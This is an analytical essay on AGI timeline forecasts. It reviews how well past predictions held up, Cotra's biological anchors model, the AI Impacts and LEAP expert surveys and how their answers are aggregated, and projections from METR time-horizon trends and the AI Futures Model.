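Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one. The fast trend continued. He had also treated benchmark scores as if they rose by equal steps, when a rise from 2% to 4% tends to take about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Results in mathematics, programming and time horizons all beat the forecasts largely because the fast trend continued, so these misses are closer to one repeated mistake than to several independent ones.

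The timing of the scoring also favours Todd's conclusion. By October, a forecast for the end of 2026 can already have been exceeded, but one that was too high still has two months to come true. An early count therefore includes mostly forecasts that were too low, just as a count of AGI dates that have passed includes only those that were too early. But timing can't explain every result in the table, because AI systems had more than doubled Todd's LiveCodeBench Pro forecast a year before his deadline.

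The website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025, and their accuracy was mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that their median forecast was almost exact on FrontierMath (40% against an actual 40.7%) and on a test of machine-learning research. It was too low on computer use (60% against 72.6%) and cybersecurity (62% against 82%), and too high on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs (88% against 80.9%). The worst error was on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which was forecast to reach $16 billion and reached $30.4 billion. An out-of-date starting figure explains some of that gap, but probably not most of it.

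These people were unusually optimistic about AI, and half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. So forecasters who assumed rapid progress were about right on benchmarks, which supports Todd's view that the typical forecaster underestimated how fast AI would improve.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has worked on AI forecasts since 2020, came third in that survey and scored her next set of predictions in August 2026. In January she had picked an easier and a harder task in each of five fields, and given AI an 80% chance of doing each easier task within the year and a 20% chance of doing each harder one. If her probabilities were right, AI should do about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she judged that AI could already do, or probably could, three of the easier tasks: finishing a Pokémon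 game about as well as a ten-year-old, making a simple visual novel, and solving the hardest problem of the year's Mathematical Olympiad. She considered one harder task, producing a publishable mathematics paper, done "in spirit", although AI might not yet explain its results well enough to write the paper alone. Overall she thought milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted, though AI was still far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests.

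Choosing different forecasts would reverse the verdict. AI Forecast Ledger collects what it calls the loudest public predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five and counted one as a success. The four failures included Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. People remember bold claims that failed. They will also remember Kurzweil as a prophet if AGI arrives in 2029, even though somebody was bound to come close with dozens of dates published.

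### Biological anchors

Before the recent boom, the most influential attempt to calculate a date for AGI was Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report for Open Philanthropy. Her median estimate was in the 2050s. Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, reviewed the report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). He concluded that most of its reasoning was sound but its date was about twenty years too late.

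Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train an AGI, using several biological comparisons, or anchors. Some started from the computing power of a human brain and varied according to whether the AI had to learn tasks lasting seconds, hours or years. The highest used the computation done by all animal brains over evolutionary history, about 10^45 operations. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, had taken about 10^23. Cotra gave each anchor a weight.

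She then estimated how quickly developers would reach the effective compute each anchor requires. Effective compute grows when companies spend more, when chips become cheaper, and when better algorithms get more out of the same chips. Each anchor implies an arrival year, and the weights combine those years into a probability distribution.

Alexander thinks the general idea has held up well. AI has improved mainly through more computation and steadily better algorithms, without the sudden change of approach that some critics expected. Cotra's forecasts of spending and chip prices were close. The odd-looking anchors had little effect on the forecast date because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out. Using only the anchor based on a human brain, with tasks that take hours to days, gives nearly the same date.

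The large error was in how fast algorithms would improve. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, but later data from Epoch AI put the gain at about 200%, or a factor of three. Her main source, the image-recognition study that Davidson also used, found a 44-fold gain over seven years, or about 70% a year. She lowered that figure because she thought researchers improve faster on a narrow test they can aim at directly than they would on AGI. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on easy ones like that test, so even the unadjusted figure would have been too low. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this input than on any other major one.

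By Alexander's account, Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. If AGI needs 10^12 times the effective compute of 2020, reaching it takes nearly 22 years at the slower rate (log(10^12)/log(3.6)) and under 12 at the faster one. Correcting only the yearly rate of algorithmic progress, from 1.3-fold to 3.0-fold, shortens the 22 years to about 13, so this one input accounts for most of the difference. Davidson's later version of the model, which added AI's contribution to AI research, gave a median of 2043. When John Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into that version in 2025, it gave 2030.

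Alexander checks Cotra's inputs against measurements, but AGI has not arrived, so he calls her date of the 2050s too late by comparing it with what forecasters believe now. She could have been wrong about algorithms and still not far off on the date if AGI needs something that extra training doesn't supply, which would make her anchors too low. Even so, under the revised model, anyone who accepted her method in 2020 should now expect AGI much sooner.

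### Do early capabilities mean early AGI?

Forecasters could have underestimated both how fast AI would improve and how far it had to go. Something like this happened with chess. Many early researchers believed that a program able to play great chess would have captured the core of human thought. The champion chess program that Simon predicted arrived in 1997, thirty years late, and could only play chess.

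The milestones that people forecast today have a similar weakness. Forecasters need clearly stated tasks with clear results, and developers can train AI most easily on tasks of that kind. Cotra acknowledged that she had chosen her milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which made them disproportionately easy for AI, and she did not think their early arrival should automatically raise her probability for the most extreme outcomes. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, likewise reports that the models of early 2026 repeatedly beat its author's expectations. The impressive demonstrations it describes involved software tasks whose results are easy to check.

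In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. AI Forecast Ledger counts his forecast as a miss, although a headcount is weak evidence of who reads scans more accurately. Hinton may have been much closer to right about reading scans than about the need for radiologists.

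In programming, too, passing a test differs from doing the job. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog cites work by METR, the research organisation that measures time horizons. METR found that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified. When the maintainers' judgement replaced the tests, one model's time horizon fell from about 50 minutes to about 8. The drop may not mean a long delay, because Redwood Research estimates that METR's horizons doubled roughly every three and a half months during 2025, and at that rate a sixfold gap closes in about nine months. The gap would matter much more if it widened as tasks grew longer, or if some parts of the work hardly improved.

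Revenue is the best evidence against the view that only test scores are rising. Customers pay for what they find useful, and in the comparisons by Epoch AI and Todd, both groups of forecasters who predicted revenue for 2025 or 2026 guessed too low, with Todd himself the only exception. Still, $100 billion a year is small compared with the world's wages, and companies could earn it by selling help with the parts of jobs that AI already does well. The lack of any large effect on GDP or employment is consistent with that explanation, but also with AGI arriving early, since Todd expected both fast progress and an economy that carried on much as before.

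Epoch AI's survey offers a more direct test. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected it later, with a small difference in favour of the later group. Accuracy on benchmarks gave no reason to prefer either group's dates. Some people with late dates expect benchmark scores to rise quickly but think benchmarks measure the wrong thing. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. Early results on FrontierMath give him little reason to change his mind, but they should matter a lot to a researcher who put AGI late because they thought AI would not solve famous mathematical problems until the 2050s.

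## Surveys of AI researchers and panels of forecasters

Surveys of a defined group include people who would never have volunteered a date, so their results lean less towards early dates than published predictions do. AI Impacts ran the best-known surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the latest, the combined forecast was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about occupations instead of tasks in the same survey, the date for a 50% chance was 2098.

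### Whom AI Impacts asks

AI Impacts invites people who have recently published at leading venues for AI research to take its surveys. In 2016 and 2022 these venues were two large conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which went to 18,459 working email addresses and received responses from 2,778 people, or 15%. AI Impacts offered each respondent $50. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so that people's views on a particular question would not affect whether they took part.

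Because 85% of the invited researchers did not respond, the answers could still be unrepresentative. In *FAQ*, a 2025 post defending the survey's methods, Grace considers a 15% response rate typical or better for a survey like this one. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26% and implies a rate of around 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so hardly anyone left because they disliked the later questions. The sample did underrepresent researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia. They were only 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee and expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others, so a full response would have given a slightly earlier date.

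Researchers at the leading AI companies are a bigger omission. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio (2026), AI Impacts sent invitations for the December 2024 round to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, a rate of 10%. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. The organisers think the sample probably contains too few researchers from frontier companies, because these companies publish less and less at the venues where AI Impacts finds its names. The heads of these companies expect much faster progress than the typical expert. If their staff agree with them, the survey date is later than the field as a whole expects.

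### From three answers to one curve

Respondents to the HLMI question estimate when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, excluding tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. They are asked to consider what is feasible, whether or not it is adopted, and to assume that science continues without major disruption.

Each respondent gives three points on an arrival distribution. A random half of them say how many years it will take until the chance of HLMI reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half give the chance that it will arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. (For other milestones the longest period is 50 years. The 40 was a mistake in an early round, and AI Impacts kept it so that the rounds would stay comparable.)

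Three points don't say what a person believes about the years in between. Grace and colleagues therefore fit a gamma distribution to each person's answers. This is a family of lopsided curves that start at zero and have a long tail to the right, and two numbers determine the shape of each one. The fitting procedure picks the curve with the smallest squared distance from the three stated probabilities. If Fᵢ(t) is the chance that respondent i's curve gives to arrival within t years, the combined forecast for N respondents is the plain average,

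F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t))/N,

and the published date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. It is a property of the averaged curve, and it need not be the year that a typical respondent would name.

In 2023, respondents who were asked for years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. Each person saw only one format, so no one could notice the contradiction. The published date of 2047, 24 years ahead, combines the two with equal weight. Respondents asked for probabilities also gave later dates in the earlier surveys, and nobody knows which format is more accurate.

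The same thing happens with much more concrete questions. Respondents who were asked for the chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043 gave a median answer of 50%. But when others were asked for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, about 85% of them named 2043 or earlier. Most people have a fairly clear idea of what a shop assistant does, so vagueness about the meaning of "every task" can't be the whole cause.

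### How the dates moved

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes its questions as nearly identical to those in earlier rounds, so the forecast dates are unusually easy to compare over time.

| Round | 50% chance of HLMI by | Years ahead | 50% chance of full automation of labour by | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | after 2121 | over 105 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 142 |
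| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 74 |

AI Impacts first published the HLMI date from its 2022 survey as 2059 and later corrected it to 2060. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports another survey, conducted in late 2019, between the first two rounds. Some of the AI researchers who responded had also taken part in 2016. But it defines human-level machine intelligence as the ability to do "every or almost every task", which is a lower bar than "every task", so its results don't belong in the table.

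The expected date of HLMI hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in about 14 months. The sample also grew, from 738 respondents at two conferences to 2,778 at six venues. This does not seem to explain the shift, because in 2023 respondents from the original two conferences gave answers very similar to everyone else's. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released and two open letters about the dangers of AI were widely publicised.

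Respondents' forecasts for specific tasks changed much less. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both rounds, such as folding laundry, the expected dates moved earlier by one year on average, though they moved later for 11 tasks. By comparison, the expected wait fell by 37% for HLMI and by 35% for full automation.

This could have been a sensible response to the news. A chatbot that handles thousands of different requests is better evidence of progress toward generality than of progress on tasks like laundry, and a researcher might have concluded that fewer separate breakthroughs were still needed. It could also have been a change of mood after a year of widespread talk about AI. In December 2024, however, researchers named a date five years earlier still, which is some evidence against a passing mood.

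The 2016 survey, the first in the series, found the same contrast between tasks and general ability. Respondents expected AI to outperform people at translating languages by 2024 and at writing high-school essays by 2026, but they did not expect HLMI until 2061 (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*).

### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts also asks some respondents about full automation of labour, which applies the same standard to occupations instead of tasks. Respondents in all four rounds placed full automation at least 56 years after HLMI, even though machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

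The gap appears in the raw answers, before anyone fits a curve to them. The table shows the 2023 medians, which Adamczewski (2024) published in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a re-analysis for AI Impacts.

| Question | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
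| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (full automation) | 50% | 10% |

The gap between the forecasts for HLMI and full automation narrowed from 104 years in 2022 to 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. But the wait for full automation was 3.7 times the wait for HLMI in 2022, 3.9 times in 2023 and 4.1 times in 2024. Whatever causes the difference multiplies the expected wait by about four, even though researchers' expectations of AI have changed a lot over that period.

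Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but they list several possibilities. One is that only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, so people answering the other question might be allowing for wars or economic collapse. This explanation is hard to believe. In Adamczewski's recalculation of the 2023 results, the chance of full automation reaches 20% in 2051, when the chance of HLMI is already above 50%. For disruption alone to explain this gap, respondents would have to see at least a 60% chance of major disruption to science by 2051.

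Another possibility is that respondents read "full automation" as a prediction of what employers will actually do. The question explicitly rules this out, but Sarma and colleagues' review for RAND still describes the estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Some respondents probably made the same mistake, though 56 years would be a long delay in adopting machines that are better and cheaper than the workers they replace.

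Respondents might also think of physical work when they hear "occupation" but not "task", though other answers from 2023 count against this explanation. Respondents expected AI to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house in 17 years, sooner than they expected HLMI. When AI Impacts asked which existing occupation would be among the last to be automated, the most common answers were jobs in computing and mathematics (91 answers), which are close to the respondents' own, followed by science (77), healthcare (56), management (49) and the arts and media (39).

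The way the full automation question is asked may best explain why its dates are later than those for HLMI. Respondents first estimate when machines will be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation they expect to be automated last. They therefore have a hard case in mind when they give a date for full automation, and may take "every occupation" literally. Respondents asked about HLMI don't get these preliminary questions, and may picture a machine that is good at most things. AI Impacts could check this by asking half of the HLMI respondents the same preliminary questions.

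The pattern of opinion fits this account. Adamczewski found that answers about the chance of full automation by 2080 or 2100 formed two large clusters, one near zero and the other near certainty. A date such as 2098 is therefore a balance between two groups, and few people may think the chance reaches 50% around then. Answers about HLMI also vary widely but don't split in this way.

The HLMI date is the more relevant of the two for AGI, because a single occupation that resists automation would delay full automation indefinitely but would make no difference to AGI. Even HLMI is a stricter standard than AGI if respondents read "every task" literally, since that includes physical work, but it is unclear whether they do.

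### How the analysis changes the result

Adamczewski also tested how much the published dates depend on the way AI Impacts processed the answers. He expected the gamma curve to be a weak point. A curve with two adjustable numbers can't pass through three arbitrary points, and the fit was extremely poor for about 15% of respondents. One person thought the event had a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. When Adamczewski used more flexible curves that matched all three answers exactly, the combined forecast barely changed. Most of the original fits were acceptable, and the bad ones had little effect on the combined forecast.

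How the individual forecasts are combined matters more. If three researchers give HLMI a 2%, 10% and 90% chance by 2040, the mean is 34% and the median is 10%. If the same three give 20%, 90% and 99% by 2100, the mean is 70% and the median is 90%. The mean curve starts higher and flattens out sooner than the median curve because the researchers who expect HLMI soonest pull it up in the early years and the most sceptical hold it down later. In the survey data the two curves cross somewhere near the middle, so both methods give about the same year for a 50% chance. But they give different chances for the next ten years, the period that matters for dates between 2028 and 2035.

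Other methods fail on this data. Averaging the years gives a mean wait of 784,000 years for a 50% chance of full automation, because AI Impacts recorded answers of "never" as 100 million years. Many statisticians prefer to take the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to very small probabilities. For two people who say 1% and 10%, it gives 3.2%, compared with an ordinary mean of 5.5%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the geometric mean falls to 1.0%, while the ordinary mean barely changes. But a single answer of exactly 0% makes the geometric mean zero, and many respondents gave that answer.

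Adamczewski chose the median mostly for convenience and had very low confidence that it was an improvement. He was more confident that AI Impacts should merge the questions about tasks and occupations, since in principle they cover the same thing. The table compares his version of the method with the original, using the 2023 answers.

| Forecast | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
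| HLMI, mean of all respondents | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation of labour, mean of all respondents | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions merged, median of all respondents | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His recalculated date for full automation is 2110, compared with the published 2116. Merging the questions moves the 50% date from 2047 to 2073, a bigger change than the surveys showed over eight years of AI progress.

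He argues for merging partly because of how people use the results. Of the 20 articles he looked at that cite the 2023 survey, seven gave a date for HLMI or full automation. Six of those reported only HLMI, and one reported both. In *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), which announced the previous round, the organisers had already described their headline figure as biased because it left out the question that produces much later dates.

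A merged date is a fair summary of what researchers say about machines replacing all human work. As a forecast of AGI, it is probably too late, because half of its weight comes from answers about the occupation that is hardest to automate. Citing only "2047" is also misleading, because readers can't tell that a small change in the question's wording would have produced a date in the next century.

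A single year also doesn't convey how much the researchers disagree. In the merged data, a quarter of them gave full automation of tasks or occupations less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. Yet when Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much they thought their views on HLMI differed from the typical AI researcher's, only 10% said "a lot".

### The LEAP panel

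The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel surveys the same people every month, whereas AI Impacts draws a new sample for each survey. A change in LEAP's answers is therefore more likely to mean that individuals have changed their minds. Its experts include AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which the panel gave dates for AGI. The survey defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 human performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour.

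The institute asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists, and in what year this would happen if it did. The median expert gave an 80% chance. Assuming it happens before 2100, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

The condition makes these dates earlier than they would be in an overall forecast. Multiplying the experts' figures by 80% gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, with the overall chance reaching 50% in about 2057. These figures are approximate because the expert with the median probability and the expert with the median date may be different people. LEAP's median date of 2050 excludes the possibility that AGI never arrives, so it may not be directly comparable with medians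 from other sources, which may include that possibility.

LEAP's dates are later than AI Impacts' 2042, although its definition of AGI is easier to meet than HLMI in most respects and its panel had seen 16 more months of progress. The definition requires no physical work, allows failure on a tenth of the tasks, and lets the system cost more than a person. Part of the difference in dates may come from the panel's economists and policy researchers, who may expect slower progress than people who publish on machine learning. LEAP also requires that the system be on sale and that a majority of the panel recognise it as AGI, which may explain some of the difference.

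The panel's experts also either expected a marked slowdown or had not kept up with the trend. In the same survey, their median date for an AI that completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2030, while superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. The longest time horizon at that success rate was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before it closed three weeks later, METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. At the doubling rate that Redwood Research estimated for 2025, the time horizon would reach eight hours about five months later. The experts' late date for AGI is less convincing if it depends on steps like this one taking until 2030, though a forecaster who thinks that time horizons measure the wrong thing could still hold to 2050.

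Experts and superforecasters on the panel have slightly raised their forecasts of AI's importance. The institute asked twice, nine months apart, how important AI would be by 2040 on Nate Silver's "Technological Richter Scale", where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's average barely changed. Most individuals stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

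### Forecasting what the panel will say

Some of LEAP's questions ask members to predict the panel's future opinion, which can differ from predicting what AI will do. The institute's launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. A critic objected in the comments that this misreported the answers. Members had been predicting whether the panel would judge progress in 2030 to be slow, moderate or rapid. The institute revised both the report and the post.

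The wording matters because the same answer can reflect different beliefs about how likely rapid progress is. Suppose a forecaster expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" in 2030. She might think there is a 23% chance of rapid progress so obvious that everyone will choose it, and that otherwise no one will. Or she might be certain that progress will be moderate and expect 23% of the panel to exaggerate it, in which case she gives rapid progress no chance.

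Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, also objected to the choice of scenarios. Respondents had to divide their answers among three scenarios, and even the slowest assumes progress that some people doubt will happen by 2030. Sceptics could not express that doubt, so the results would overstate how much progress the panel expects.

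The AGI question avoids the problem with the 23% figure because it asks for the chance that a majority will agree, and the institute reports the answer as a chance. But it still measures agreement, and a panel might take years to accept that a system meets the definition, or might accept it too readily after an impressive product launch. The advantage of a vote is that it gives the question a clear way to be settled, whereas people could dispute whether AGI exists for a decade.

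Requiring agreement that AGI has arrived distorts a forecast much more when the agreement must come from one person. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030. The other 99% includes the chance that AGI arrives but Bostrom disagrees or says nothing. Their more direct forecast was a 50% chance of "advanced AI" by 2060.

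### What survey dates can support

The surveys' probabilities for the years up to 2035 vary widely. In the 2023 results, the probability of HLMI reaches 20% in 2031 and 50% in 2047, and linear interpolation gives about 28% by 2035. The probability of full automation does not reach 10% until 2037. LEAP's experts give AGI about a 20% chance by 2039, and therefore a lower chance by 2035. A forecaster whose median falls before 2035 is thus well ahead of the average in every group surveyed, but many individuals in those groups hold similar views. In 2023, at least 15% of the researchers who gave probabilities put the chance of HLMI within ten years at 50% or more.

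According to Sarma and colleagues, central estimates from prediction markets and models based on computing power had already moved further by early 2026, to the 2030s. Survey forecasts also go out of date quickly. AI Impacts published the December 2024 results in September 2026, so researchers' estimate of 2042 was already more than 18 months old when it was published.

The direction of change in these forecasts is more trustworthy than the dates. If a question's wording makes people give dates that are too late, it should do so by a similar proportion in every round, and the steady factor of four between the answers for tasks and occupations suggests that it does. The fall in the expected wait from 45 years to 18 can't come from the wording, because AI Impacts kept it the same. Superforecasters moved in the same direction, from 2060 in the 2022 tournament to a conditional 2047 in 2026, although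 the definitions differ. But these groups all read the same news, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had changed their minds independently.

The trend toward earlier dates is also a poor reason to subtract a few more years from the most recent survey's date. If AI researchers could foresee that they would give an earlier date in the next survey, they should have given it already. If they are slow to take in new evidence, as their nearly unchanged forecasts between 2016 and 2022 suggest, some adjustment is fair, but its size should depend on what has happened in AI since they answered.

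## How individual forecasters derive a date from trends

Forecasters who put AGI between 2028 and 2035 mostly derive the date by extending a trend. They pick a measure that has grown at a fairly steady rate, decide what level would mean AGI or an earlier milestone has arrived, and calculate when the measure will reach that level. Many of them start from METR's time horizon, which 80,000 Hours calls probably the most important benchmark in the world. Others use AI companies' revenue or how much AI speeds up programmers.

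### How METR measures a time horizon

METR has a set of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. An AI system then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its results. If h is the length of task at which the system succeeds half the time, its chance of success on a task of length t is

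p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is h, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which p(t) equals 0.8.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long a task would take a person, and AI usually finishes such tasks several times faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length. On tasks that would take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

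*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the set of tasks and found a similar doubling time of 196 days over the whole period, but 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The old set had given 165 days since 2023, so the choice of tasks affects these figures. Many forecasters now use a doubling time of about four months.

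Some of the recent growth in time horizons may have been easier to achieve than it looks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that each tenfold increase in length makes a task harder by the same amount. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4's horizon was about 3.5 minutes, near the bottom of this range. But growth stayed fast above 30 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, reached 320 minutes. That is one doubling every 3.7 months, although two uncertain measurements are weak evidence of a trend.

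METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Only 31 of the 228 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for just five of those and relies on estimates for the rest. Once a system succeeds at most of the long tasks, it fails too few of them to show where its success rate falls to 50%. The confidence interval for Opus 4.5 already ran from under 3 hours to over 12.

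Errors in the task lengths add to the problem. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting them might lower the leading systems' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. The same correction might raise 80% horizons by about 20%. An 80% horizon of a few hours is a safer starting point for a forecast because it falls well within the range that the tasks cover.

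### From three hours to a work-year

In May 2026 the longest 80% horizon was 3.1 hours, for the preview of Anthropic's Mythos. If the required horizon is T hours and each doubling takes d months, the wait is

d × log₂(T/3.1).

A work-year is about 2,000 hours. Getting there from 3.1 hours takes 9.3 doublings, and getting to three work-years takes 10.9.

| Doubling time | 80% horizon reaches one work-year | 80% horizon reaches three work-years |
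|---|---|---|
| 89 days | August 2028 | January 2029 |
| 4 months | Mid-2029 | January 2030 |
| 7 months | Late 2031 | September 2032 |

Tripling the target delays the date by only 6 to 11 months at the two slower rates. Slowing the pace from one doubling every four months to one every seven delays it by more than two years, so the target matters less than the pace. Raising the starting horizon by 20%, in line with METR's correction, makes the dates one or two months earlier.

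The calculation assumes that the pace stays constant. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January figures, argues that it will probably slow in 2026 or 2027. The faster growth since 2024 came with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a problem. This training could expand quickly at first because it used a tiny share of computing power, but once its share is large, it can grow only as fast as total computing power. 80,000 Hours reports that it already takes up most of the computing power used in training. Later doublings could instead come faster, because a system that can manage a month-long project may already have most of the skills for a year-long one.

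Nobody knows whether each doubling is an equal step. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI has equal units, as temperature does. Fithian's easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes is an example of unequal steps, and there could be another easy stretch, or an unusually hard one, beyond 30 minutes.

Even if the trend holds, the table's dates are for software tasks and don't directly show when AGI will arrive. In its notes on the method's limits, METR (2026) found that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, a gap of five to seven doublings. If all these horizons grow at the same rate, the gap is about two years with a doubling time of four months, or three to four years with a doubling time of seven months. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had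 a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen.

The task lengths in the calculation are also based on how long a newcomer would take. METR gives its human testers little background, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knows the project might need far less time. This affects how to read Naam's figures from inside AI companies. After his own adjustment for impossible tasks and faulty tools, AI reached 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He finds that the horizons people infer for the same systems from benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times as long.

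Naam acknowledges that an expert may be up to ten times faster than METR's testers. If experts are ten times faster, the remaining gaps are about fourfold and threefold, or seven to eight months of progress at four months per doubling. If they are no faster, the gaps come to about 20 months. Either delay would still leave many forecasts inside the 2028 to 2035 range. Naam's finding that the horizon inside OpenAI also grows far more slowly is more damaging to these forecasts, because the gap would then widen every month. However, his evidence for this covers only June to October 2026, and OpenAI changed its method during that time.

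### The AI Futures Model

The simple calculation also leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up AI research. The AI Futures Project tries to include this effect in its model by simulating the growth of effective compute, which Cotra also projected in her biological anchors report.

In the original version, a forecaster entered the current time horizon, its current doubling time, how much easier or harder later doublings would be, and the horizon an automated coder would need. These four inputs determine how much effective compute the automated coder requires. The AI Futures Project revised two of them in April 2026. Kokotajlo lowered the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

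The simulation then works forward from the present. Companies add chips, and researchers find better algorithms at a rate that depends on how much coding they can do and how many experiments they can run. As effective compute rises, AI does more of the coding, which speeds up the discovery of better algorithms and raises effective compute further. The automated coder arrives when effective compute reaches the required level.

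Reaching TED-AI takes more than automated coding, because researchers also have to choose worthwhile experiments and draw the right lessons from them. The AI Futures Project calls this skill research taste, and Lifland assumes that the best researchers' taste is worth about four times that of a typical one. In the simulation, AI's taste also improves as effective compute grows. After the automated coder arrives, AI therefore gradually takes over the rest of the research, and the faster progress leads to TED-AI. The speed is limited because automating researchers doesn't by itself provide more chips for their experiments, and because a company has to train a new model before it can benefit from a better training method. The August 2026 version simulates these training runs explicitly, which makes a very fast transition less likely. According to 80,000 Hours, the group usually estimates a gap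 of one to three years between the automated coder and TED-AI.

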